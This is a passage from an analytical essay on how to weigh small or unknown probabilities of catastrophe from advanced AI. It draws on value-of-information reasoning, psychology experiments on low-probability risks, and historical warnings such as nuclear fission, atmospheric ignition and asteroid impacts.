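Suppose they could learn from a study which figure is correct. If it is 0.1%, they will carry on without the precaution and expect to lose 1 unit. If it is 3%, they will take the precaution and expect to lose 20. The average is 10.5 units, which is 2.25 less than they would expect to lose without the study. The study is therefore worth up to 2.25 units, nearly half the cost of the precaution.

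This depends on whether the study could change the decision. If the two possible figures were 2% and 8%, the person would take the precaution either way, so the study would not help them decide. Calling for more research can therefore be a way of putting off a decision that the evidence already supports. People who call for it should be able to say which result would make them act and which would make them stop worrying. Research can also make precautions cheaper or more effective, which may matter more than a better estimate of p.

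Keeping options open is valuable for the same reason. Suppose we will learn the answer next year without any effort, and the catastrophe can't happen before then. Keeping the precaution available until next year, instead of taking it now, would be worth up to 2.25 units. A government might do this by training inspectors or working out how it would stop a dangerous system. Avoiding irreversible steps also keeps options open. An AI company that keeps a model on its own computers can still release it for anyone to download later, but it can't get every copy back after a release.

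The effect of waiting for better evidence depends on who waits, however. If a regulator waits before restricting AI, companies carry on, whereas a company that waits before building a more powerful system leaves things as they are. Sunstein quotes guidance for US agencies, in force until 2023, which suggested that they might put off a decision while they gathered data but also warned that delay has drawbacks. His example is the coronavirus pandemic, in which delay could kill many people. Ideally, officials would compare the drawbacks of waiting with the value of what they would learn, but he notes that they usually know too little to do so, which is also why they want to wait.

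### Outcomes nobody has listed

Any table of gains and losses assumes that someone knows which possibilities to list. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is the main obstacle for advanced AI. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. There is no list of what AI might do that compares with what is known about the harms of medicines. A drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage is and how to measure it.

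An incomplete list of risks can mislead people even if every number on it is correct. Suppose a general precaution against AI disasters is worth taking only if the total risk exceeds 1%. Analysts consider four kinds of disaster, estimate their total risk at 0.6%, and advise against the precaution. If kinds they haven't imagined add another 0.6%, their advice is wrong. Carpenter and colleagues borrow the name "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened. Sunstein quotes a similar observation by Keynes, that people largely ignore future changes whose character they know nothing about.

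Carpenter and colleagues want to lengthen the list in an organised way. An agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and where people might have stopped it. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would then estimate how likely those events are and how much damage they would do. The agency would publish the story with a revised estimate of the total risk, and then write another story. The US government already does something like this for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material across Atlanta, although no such attack has ever happened.

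In Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model, repeating these steps gives better estimates than relying on past events alone. It can also calm people, because a frightening but vague possibility may look much less likely once someone has to spell out how it would happen. The model assumes that nobody forgets a scenario once someone has imagined it, and that each scenario is detailed enough for the underwriters to value. The underwriters are the weak point. For the Atlanta bomb, they can draw on what they know about explosions, property prices and medical bills. For an AI system that escapes human control, they would be guessing at the most important steps, and their guesses wouldn't necessarily be better than anyone else's.

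It is also impossible to know how much of the list is still missing. If each new round of stories turns up serious dangers that nobody had considered, many more are probably missing. If the writers keep producing variations on the same few disasters, either the list is nearly complete or they can't imagine the rest. This uncertainty is a reason to spend part of any budget on measures that don't depend on predicting which disaster will happen, such as backup systems for electricity and water or a reliable way to shut down a large computing centre.

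## Experiments on how people treat rare and unfamiliar dangers

Psychologists and economists have studied how people handle tiny or unknown probabilities, mostly by having volunteers gamble for small sums. In a 2008 book chapter, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used such research to argue that familiar errors of judgment could distort people's views of threats to humanity's survival. He wrote that people judge a danger partly by how easily they can remember an example, and nobody can remember a human extinction. He also mentioned homeowners who turn down flood insurance even when the price is far below the expected loss. If errors like these explain why many people aren't worried about AI, their lack of worry is poor evidence that AI is safe. But in several experiments, people have worried too much about rare events.

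### Insurance against a red chip

McClelland, Schulze and colleagues (1987) found in *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* that people made both mistakes in the same game. The US Environmental Protection Agency, which funded the work, was dealing with polluted sites whose neighbours were often far more frightened than scientists thought necessary.

In front of a group of eight economics students, the researchers put 100 poker chips in a bag and drew one. A white chip earned each student $1, and a red chip cost each uninsured student $4. Forty students faced bags with 1, 10, 20 and 40 red chips, and another 24 faced bags with 60 and 90. Before each draw, all eight students in the group bid for insurance, and the four highest bidders got it at the price of the fifth-highest bid. Since a buyer's own bid didn't set the price, nobody had a reason to bid more or less than the insurance was worth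 to them.

When the bag held 20 or more red chips, the average bid was close to the expected loss. With one red chip, the expected loss was 4 cents, and the average bid was about two and a half times that. More than a quarter of the bids were zero, and the rest averaged more than three times the expected loss.

McClelland and colleagues think that people start by deciding whether a risk deserves any attention. Those who decide that it does then think of the full loss and reduce it, because the loss may not happen, but they don't reduce it enough. If p is the probability, L is the loss and b is the share of the reduction that people fail to make, the bid is

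pL + b(L − pL)

The students' bids fitted a b of about 2.3%. With 40 red chips, such a small error raises the bid by only about 3%. With one red chip, the bid becomes

$0.04 + 0.023 × $3.96 ≈ $0.13

which is more than three times the expected loss. Taken literally, the formula implies that people would pay about as much to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster as they should pay to avoid one with a 2.3% chance. A sceptic might suspect that some of the 1% and 5% estimates for an AI catastrophe come from the same habit of starting with the disaster and not adjusting far enough. That is possible, but the students were naming prices rather than probabilities, and they never faced odds longer than one in a hundred.

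A second experiment, with 48 students, raised the loss to $40 and kept a single red chip in the bag for 50 rounds. The bids split in the same way. They averaged about five times the expected loss at the start and about twice the expected loss after 32 white chips in a row. The researchers had secretly arranged for the red chip to come out in round 33. Right afterwards, the share of students making more than token bids fell from about 80% to 67%. Some apparently thought a second red chip was now less likely, though they had no reason to think so because the chip went back into the bag after every draw.

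In the $4 game, a run of white chips had the opposite effect. The share of students who bid anything rose from 60% to 80% over ten white draws, as if a red chip were overdue. People can evidently take a long period without a disaster as a sign that they are safe or that one is due, even when they have watched someone count the chips.

Ignoring the risk was a less costly mistake than overpaying for insurance. Over a hundred rounds with one red chip, students who kept buying insurance paid about $100 to avoid an expected loss of $40, and some of them went broke. Students who always bid zero typically lost $40 once. McClelland and colleagues concluded that people who can't judge a low risk accurately are better off dismissing it. This is probably the best experimental support for ignoring remote dangers, but it depends on the loss being small enough to survive. The students could lose $40 and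 play the next round. If a red chip had ended the game for everybody, the money saved in ninety-nine uninsured rounds would have done little to make up for it.

The researchers found a similar split outside the laboratory, among people living near a landfill in Monterey Park, California. Some residents thought the threat to their health was about as small as that from saccharin, an artificial sweetener, while others compared it to smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. Scientific tests had found no significant risk, but McClelland and colleagues didn't claim this disproved the fears of the worried residents, who might turn out to be right one day. The researchers could be sure the students had made mistakes only because they knew how many red chips were in the bag. The true risk from AI is unknown, as it was for the landfill, so no one can check people's judgments of it in that way.

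Other insurance experiments support the split, but their results differ on which mistake is more common. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation is that they ignored any probability below some threshold, much as Monton recommends. But when participants in later work risked real money, they bought more insurance against less likely losses with the same expected loss.

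Not knowing the odds seems to increase concern. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes an experiment on how much people would pay for protection against very small chances of losing large sums of money. Whether the chances were exact or vague, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the chances were vague, fewer people would pay nothing and the rest would pay more. People could therefore worry more about AI when the danger is vague than when they are given an exact figure, although a large group might still ignore it.

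### Telling small probabilities apart

Whether a precaution against AI is worth its cost may depend on whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%, but most people find it hard to feel the difference between such numbers. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people information about the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that people were willing to pay about the same for insurance, on average, whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. They also offered roughly the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

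Each person saw only one of the figures. People who see both can tell which is larger, but they may still give too little weight to the size of the difference. In another study that Sunstein describes, people who considered both risks would pay only 20% more to reduce their chance of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first reduction is three times as large. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need a lot of context, such as comparisons with the risk of dying in a car accident, before they can judge low probabilities. Extinction through AI can't be compared with a similar disaster of known probability, so someone who hears "1%" and someone who hears "0.01%" may both just think "small".

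Most laboratory studies of rare events use probabilities of 5% or more. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, tested probabilities as low as 1 in 10,000. They gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points each, worth 10 cents per thousand, and asked them to choose between two gambles online. Some participants chose between a gamble with a small chance of losing all their points and one with no such chance, and slightly more of them chose the safe one. For the others, even the safer gamble had a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything. The riskier one had fifteen times that chance but a better prize, and most of this group chose it.

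A second experiment with 485 people made ruin about ten times as likely, so the safer gamble was clearly the better bet. When both gambles could ruin them, people still leaned towards the riskier one. Perfors and Van Dam think participants noticed whether a gamble carried a risk of ruin but paid little attention to how large it was. If only one option could ruin them, they tended to avoid it, and if both could, they compared the prizes.

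The same thing could happen in an argument about AI. Cowen says of the aeroplane that nobody has the option of staying on the ground, which implies that every choice is dangerous. That may well be true, since slowing AI down could also lead to disaster. But people who accept it may stop asking which choice is more dangerous and pick the one with the bigger benefits. The experiments only modestly support this worry, because nobody in them stood to lose more than about 70 cents of starting bonus. Participants behaved much the same whether they had 3,000 points to lose or 7,000.

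How people respond to a risk can also depend on the period they consider. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested the effect of telling people their total risk over many years. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has about a 26% chance of flooding at least once in thirty years, and the larger number may persuade more owners to buy insurance. In six experiments with real incentives, the paper found that the effect did not shrink when people made the decision repeatedly and saw what happened each time. For AI, though, nobody has a reliable yearly figure to calculate a total from.

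### Reading the odds and learning from experience

People also treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), tested this with 100 students at the Technion, a university in Israel. Half the students read the exact odds of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen and could press them as often as they liked to see what each paid. They then chose one button to play for real, at 2 cents a point. Each student faced three of six problems, including these:

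| Choice | Read the odds | Sampled the outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accept a sure loss of 3 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Prefer a 10% chance of winning 32 to a sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| Prefer a 2.5% chance of winning 32 to a 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

Across the six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average. People who read the odds acted as if rare events were more likely than they were, and people who learned from their own samples acted as if rare events were less likely.

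Much of the difference came from small samples. The median student pressed the buttons only 15 times per problem before choosing. Eighteen of the 25 students offered a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw the prize. Across all problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than expected from its true probability. Students who had seen a rare bad outcome less often than expected chose the gamble with that outcome 92% of the time, while the others chose it 50% of the time.

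Dirk Wulff and colleagues later pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people from earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained even when people had seen rare events about as often as the probabilities predicted. The size of the gap varied a lot with the type of choice, and the difference in how people weighted probabilities appeared mainly when one option was safe and the other risky.

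Nobody can experience human extinction and then decide how much to worry about it. Perfors and Van Dam say that decisions about very rare disasters must rest on descriptions, because most people will never experience one. By that reasoning, people who hear about an AI catastrophe would resemble the students who read the odds and gave rare events too much weight. But those students read exact odds and had no reason to doubt them, while people who read about AI find estimates from zero to 99%.

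People also have plenty of experience with AI itself. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes a seizure in about 1 child in 14,000. Parents who read that figure may worry, while a doctor who has vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure may hardly think about it. An engineer who has worked with AI for twenty years is in some ways like the doctor, and may feel safe because none of those years ended in catastrophe. But a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening each year would still have about a 61% chance of not happening in fifty years, so the engineer's twenty years can't rule out a yearly risk of that size. That experience is even weaker evidence about future systems much more capable than any the engineer has used.

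So a student who has just read a book about AI takeover may worry too much, and the engineer may worry too little. The experiments don't show which of them is closer to the truth. The doctor and the parents could agree on the figure of 1 in 14,000, but the student and the engineer have no such figure to agree on.

### Fear and vivid images

Strong emotions can make people pay less attention to probability. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee that Sunstein describes, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. Other participants, who imagined a short, painful electric shock instead, would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

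Sunstein tried something similar with 83 law students, who said how much they would pay to remove arsenic from drinking water. The arsenic posed a cancer risk of either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some of the students read a gruesome description of the disease. With the plain description, the average payment rose from about $71 for the smaller risk to $194 for the larger. With the gruesome one, it rose from about $133 to $241, a smaller percentage increase, as one would expect if fear makes people pay less attention to probability. But the difference between the two increases wasn't statistically significant, and the groups had only about 20 students each, so the experiment is only suggestive.

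How people feel about the source of a danger also matters. In experiments on nuclear waste and radon, a natural radioactive gas, people felt much more threatened by nuclear waste even when the numerical risk was identical. The difference was nearly as large as the effect of making a risk 4,000 times greater. McClelland and colleagues mention New Jersey homeowners who wouldn't test their houses for radon but were very worried about barrels of mildly radioactive waste at a nearby old factory. For some of them, sleeping in their own basements might have been more dangerous than sleeping in a tent beside the barrels.

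Like the barrels, AI comes from private companies that expose everyone else to whatever danger it brings, which may anger people and lead them to overestimate the risk. But it has no smell, smoke or warning fence, much like the radon, and most people know it as a helpful program on their phone.

Dangers that are easy to remember can also seem more common than they are. McClelland and colleagues cite research in which people greatly overestimated deaths from botulism, a rare form of food poisoning that gets a lot of news coverage. Sunstein treats this as a separate error from the one in the electric-shock experiment, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Someone may fear botulism because a memorable example makes it seem common, or because a frightening image makes them stop caring how common it is.

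Films about killer robots could make people worry too much or too little about AI. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* can easily picture machines turning on humanity, and might overestimate the probability of that outcome or fear it more than they should. But people may also dismiss a danger as science fiction because it reminds them of a film, and someone who expects metal soldiers might overlook a program that gains influence by being useful. The experiments with arsenic and electric shocks don't show which of these effects is strongest.

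### How bad people think extinction would be

People might also neglect extinction because they don't see what is special about it. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested this in experiments published in 2019, with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants agreed that extinction was the worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and extinction.

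In the basic version, fewer than a quarter chose the second difference, although most philosophers who write about existential risk would. The share rose when participants read that everyone would become sterile, so that humanity died out without mass killing. It also rose when the researchers reminded them of the long-term consequences, and most chose the second difference when told that survivors would build an extremely good future. People had apparently been thinking mainly about the victims and much less about later generations.

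Someone who gives more weight to the first 80% of deaths isn't necessarily making a mistake, because philosophers disagree about how much it matters if future people never exist. The finding helps explain why arguments about trillions of future lives leave many people unmoved, but it does little to explain why people ignore the risk from AI. Participants thought that extinction should be prevented, and the stakes are enormous even without counting later generations.

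### From poker chips to AI

Studies of people's views on AI catastrophe have further difficulties. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity was 50.5%. In a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers a similar question, the average was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

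One can't infer that the audience exaggerated the danger by a factor of three or ten. People chose to attend, and those who thought the subject was silly presumably stayed at home. Surveying the audience is therefore like surveying mostly the high bidders in the insurance game. The Harvard question also differed a little from the original, offered ranges instead of asking for an exact figure, and came more than two years later, after AI had become much more capable. As with Field's survey of experts, one can't tell whether the arguments changed people's minds or attracted people who already agreed. To find out, researchers would have to give the arguments to some randomly chosen people and not to others.

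Survey answers about catastrophe are also hypothetical. In McClelland and colleagues' experiment, students who only imagined the game offered about twice as much for insurance against the rarest loss as they bid when money was at stake. People who tell a pollster they would support expensive precautions against AI may likewise be less willing when they have to pay for them.

The game used real money, but the stakes were a few dollars and the researchers knew the odds. Extinction is much worse and its odds are unknown, and it's hard to say whether those conditions make people more or less careful. McClelland and colleagues expected people to reason worse about real dangers than about poker chips, because real dangers are more frightening and more complicated. But in similar experiments, business students who had learned about expected value bid close to it, even at low probabilities. Training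 may therefore remove some of these errors when people know the odds, but it can't tell them the odds of extinction.

Yudkowsky was right that such errors could lead people to neglect a threat to humanity. The zero bids and the students who never saw the rare outcome fit his argument. But the overpriced insurance and the electric shocks fit the opposite claim equally well, that people who worry about AI are overreacting to a frightening possibility. His chapter covered errors of both kinds, including the tendency to find a story more believable as details are added, which would make people too confident in an elaborate account of how AI takes over.

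McClelland and colleagues wouldn't call even the zero bids irrational, since quickly dismissing most low-probability hazards leaves people more time to think about the rest. Someone who dismisses the danger from AI this way is guessing that it doesn't deserve a closer look, and that guess is harder to defend once they learn that many experts take the danger seriously.

A bias can explain why someone holds a belief, but the belief may still be true. Someone might fear a landfill only because it smells, and the water might be poisoned anyway. Yudkowsky warned readers not to use psychology to win arguments, and advised them to look for factual errors before diagnosing mental ones. A critic who thinks fear has led someone to put the risk from AI at 20% still has to show which step in the argument for 20% is wrong. Likewise, someone who thinks LeCun is complacent still has to show what is wrong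 with his claim that countermeasures will keep pace with AI.

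## The record of past warnings

Psychology can explain why people ignore or exaggerate a warning, but it can't show whether the warning is true. History may be more useful, because people have warned of many disasters and we often know what happened next. If nearly all of those warnings had proved false, it would be sensible to pay little attention to the next one until the evidence was overwhelming.

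### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* described fourteen hazards that governments had been slow to tackle. The first reports of radiation injuries, for example, appeared in 1896, and a credible warning about asbestos followed in 1898. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of government precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

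Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second volume (2013), went looking for such cases themselves. They searched books and articles for terms like "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Many came from a few critics of regulation, including the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997). Hansen and Tickner then checked each case against scientific reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO). They accepted it as a false alarm only if a government had acted against the risk and later research had shown, with at least 67% confidence, that the risk didn't exist. Only four cases passed:

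| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government had acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms led to warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, a long American reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in 1971 in case a crop disease ruined the harvest.

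Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms shouldn't stop governments from taking precautions where they are warranted. They counted four false alarms among 88 cases, but that doesn't mean the other 95% of warnings were true. The MMR scare, in which a small 1998 study led many British parents to refuse a vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, was a false alarm by any ordinary standard. They didn't count it as one because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine. If we set aside the 32 uncertain cases, half of the remaining 56 were real risks.

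Even the 28 are open to dispute. In *Regulatory False Positives*, a reply to an earlier version of the study, Cox (2007) argued that the study's criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real. For instance, the earlier version had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

Critics had already called every case in the sample a false alarm, which should have made real false alarms easy to find. However, Hansen and Tickner point out that governments usually regulate slowly and after a lot of evidence has built up. Many false alarms therefore never lead to regulation. A government that regulated on weaker evidence would presumably respond to false alarms more often.

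The sociologist Allan Mazur found a much higher rate of false alarms, about 42%, in a different list. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book, he examined 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971 and judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of hype in the press made no difference.

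Neither count shows how often warnings of human extinction are false. If saccharin caused cancer, it would do so in only some users, so researchers can compare users with non-users and eventually settle the question. They can't make such a comparison for human extinction, because either it hasn't happened yet or nobody is left to study it.

The swine flu case also shows that a false alarm needn't be an error of reasoning. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, one of them fatally, with a flu strain resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Until then, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million Americans. The epidemic never came, and about 40 million people had the injection before officials stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease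 among recipients. By mid-December, 107 cases had been reported, including six deaths.

Hansen and Tickner don't think the decision was obviously wrong, given what experts knew. If a warning correctly says that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, there will be no disaster nine times out of ten. But Ford's advisers could have listened more carefully to dissent. One expert suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but officials thought this would be too slow. A British team had also given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed even minor symptoms.

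### Rutherford's moonshine

Nuclear energy is probably the best-known case of warnings being wrongly dismissed. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how scientists argued for almost forty years about whether anyone could release the energy inside atoms. The chemist Frederick Soddy wrote in 1903 that the Earth was a storehouse of explosives, possibly waiting for a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914.

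In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected to get useful energy from atoms was talking "moonshine". *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported under the heading "A Theory Exploded" that experiments had disproved such hopes. Twelve years later, atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Rutherford had a good reason for his view. His colleagues could split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electron volts of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If each proton carried a million electron volts, they put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context and compares the method to running an engine on antimatter made at a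 particle laboratory.

Rutherford had limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal", a condition missing from the newspaper report. Around 1930, he privately told a British defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's security. In 1936, he said that slow neutrons, which have no electric charge and enter atoms easily, opened new possibilities.

Other scientists were more dismissive. Robert Millikan, who ran the California Institute of Technology, believed that the creator had made the world foolproof and that humans were powerless to do it any titanic damage. Some evidence supported him, since the heavy elements that release energy when they split account for less than 1% of all matter. But 1% of the Earth's crust is still a lot of material. In 1922, the chemist Francis Aston mentioned that an experiment might detonate all the water on Earth, but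 he called the probability too remote to take seriously. He compared people who wanted to suppress such research to apelike ancestors complaining about fire, much as Cowen did a century later in writing about AI.

In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more, and the energy released would grow very quickly. He patented the idea and had the patent kept secret, but he didn't know of an element that would work. Alex Wellerstein points out on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that one of the reactions Szilard proposed, with beryllium, would have absorbed energy instead of releasing it, and that others needed particles nobody had found. He thinks it was reasonable for physicists to dismiss the patent at the time.

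In late December 1938, even Szilard gave up and asked the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the nuclear chain reaction. That same month, two chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, and in January he cabled London asking the Admiralty to disregard his letter. Niels Bohr had said in 1936 that useful nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. When he heard about the discovery, he struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Robert Oppenheimer first gave what he thought was a proof that uranium couldn't split, then saw the evidence on a screen and was soon talking about bombs.

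*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how Szilard tried to interest Enrico Fermi in the danger of a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said 10%. Rabi accepted the estimate but objected that 10% isn't remote if people may die of it. Their disagreement was about whether that probability was small enough to ignore.

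The physicists before 1938 were wrong about the future, but most of them weren't reasoning badly. They had strong evidence that the known methods wouldn't work. Some of them mistakenly treated this as evidence that no method would. Someone who believed Szilard in 1934 would have been right partly by luck, and we don't remember the many inventors of that time whose ideas depended on a discovery that was never made.

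### Safe under which conditions?

Some people were still giving reassurances after the discovery of fission. In 1940, *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", an article about the fear that uranium experiments might blow up New York. French researchers had started a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium under water, but it had died out because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. The researchers warned that the result might hold only for their experiment, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

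Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 paper on flawed risk calculations, examines the article in *Don't Worry* and writes that "the natural state is not a reliable indicator of the technical state". Within a few years, engineers had changed both conditions that made the French experiment safe. They made reactors possible by slowing the neutrons with materials such as graphite, and bombs possible by using forms of uranium and plutonium that fast neutrons can split.

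Ernest Rutherford and Otto Frisch made the same error. Rutherford told a friend that he slept soundly because the planet was so old that if atoms could blow it up, they would have done so long ago. Frisch, who helped to explain fission, at first ruled out a chain reaction because uranium deposits in the ground hadn't exploded. In fact, a natural chain reaction had run in a uranium deposit in what is now Gabon about two billion years earlier. It did no great damage, but that was not evidence of what purified uranium would do in a bomb.

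According to Sandberg, evidence of safety under known conditions supports a general reassurance only if people can't change the conditions, the result extends smoothly to new ones, or the danger depends on what was shown to be impossible. He applies this to the claim that AI can't be dangerous because it makes too many mistakes. Companies are working hard to reduce these mistakes, so the conditions can change. Even if AI always makes some, people also make mistakes and can still be dangerous.

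Pointing out that conditions may change is a good objection to many reassurances, but it doesn't show that the change will bring disaster. Engineers have tried to build perpetual motion machines under different conditions for centuries, and none has worked. Even if present systems are safe, someone who predicts that later ones will be dangerous still needs a reason to expect danger. Physicists had such a reason once they knew that splitting uranium released neutrons.

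Early advice about Covid-19 had a similar weakness. On 14 January 2020, the WHO passed on a preliminary finding by the Chinese authorities that there was no clear evidence of the new virus spreading between people. Six days later, a senior Chinese government adviser confirmed that it did. For weeks afterwards, officials in several Western countries still told the public that their risk was low. This was often true based on the few cases known at the time, but infections were multiplying and few people had been tested.

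Pandemics have happened many times, so Covid-19 wasn't a speculative danger in the way that AI is, and dismissing it was harder to excuse. Like the 1976 swine flu scare at Fort Dix, it began with a small group of people infected by an unfamiliar virus. Someone who had concluded from Fort Dix that such scares come to nothing would have badly misjudged the danger in 2020.

### Disasters that physicists ruled out

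People sometimes investigate a far-fetched danger and find good reasons to stop worrying. During the Second World War, physicists on the American bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The question came up during discussions of a hydrogen bomb at a July 1942 meeting in Berkeley, which *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes. Edward Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski all attended.

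(Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* (2023) quotes a talk by the software developer Maciej Cegłowski, a critic of fears about superintelligence, who calls this a legitimate concern. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can form magnesium and a helium nucleus (an alpha particle, α):

N-14 + N-14 → Mg-24 + α + 17.7 million electron volts

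If the energy from each collision caused at least one more collision, the fire would spread. Bethe soon calculated that it wouldn't, and in 1946 Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out the reasons in a report. Very hot air loses energy as radiation faster than the reactions can replace it, so the burning stops. The three still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the experimental data were poor.

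That caution was sensible. The Castle Bravo test exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and a similar error would have mattered much more here. The physicists had good reason to dismiss the danger only after they had done the calculation, whereas Aston had dismissed a similar danger in a sentence.

Particle colliders raised the same issue half a century later. Some people feared that very high-energy collisions might create a tiny black hole or a strange form of matter that would consume the Earth. Sandberg writes on his blog that physicists tended to ignore such fears, and that their initial dismissal wasn't well founded. Public pressure forced them to produce better arguments.

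The main argument for the safety of colliders is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years with more energy than any collider can reach. This is much stronger than Rutherford's similar claim that a disaster would already have happened, because the relevant collisions have actually occurred in nature. The argument still had a gap, because anything dangerous that a cosmic ray made would probably fly straight through the Earth, while a product of a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists therefore looked at very dense stars, which would trap even fast particles and have nevertheless survived.

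Nobody has a calculation for AI like the one about nitrogen, or a natural experiment like cosmic rays. People who think the danger from AI is as unreal as the danger of igniting the atmosphere may be right, but they don't yet have comparable grounds for saying so.

### From ridicule to routine

Asteroid impacts went from a fringe worry to an ordinary government responsibility within a few decades. In 1980, a team including the physicist Luis Alvarez proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. People still often laughed at astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids. Then, in July 1994, astronomers around the world watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter, and some left dark marks about as big as the Earth. By the end of the decade, NASA had a goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. In 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid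 and changed its orbit.

Responding to asteroid warnings has become routine, as the case of 2024 YR4 shows. Astronomers discovered the asteroid in December 2024 and estimated it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. In late January 2025, the estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%, and an international network issued a formal notice. The estimate reached about 3% in February, then fell close to zero by the end of the month.

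The estimated chance of an asteroid impact normally rises and then suddenly falls as observations improve, so the fall does not show that the earlier warning was a mistake. Suppose an asteroid's possible paths cover a strip 100 times as wide as the Earth, with the Earth somewhere inside it. If all the paths are equally likely, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shrink the strip to 33 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Further observations usually leave the Earth outside the strip, and the chance drops to almost nothing. About 97 in every 100 asteroids with a correct 3% estimate will miss.

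The search for dangerous asteroids went from being ridiculed to being routine because astronomers could point to craters, watch an impact on another planet and calculate orbits, and because searching cost little. Fear of AI has also become more respectable, but for different reasons. No instrument can steadily narrow the range of possible futures for AI the way telescopes narrow an asteroid's possible paths, so a 3% estimate of the danger from AI doesn't mean the same thing as the 3% estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4.

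### Famine, nanomachines and the year 2000

Some warnings from serious scientists were badly overstated. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Terrible famines did occur that decade, including one in Bangladesh, but none on that scale, and the world's death rate fell. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, greatly increased harvests in India and elsewhere.

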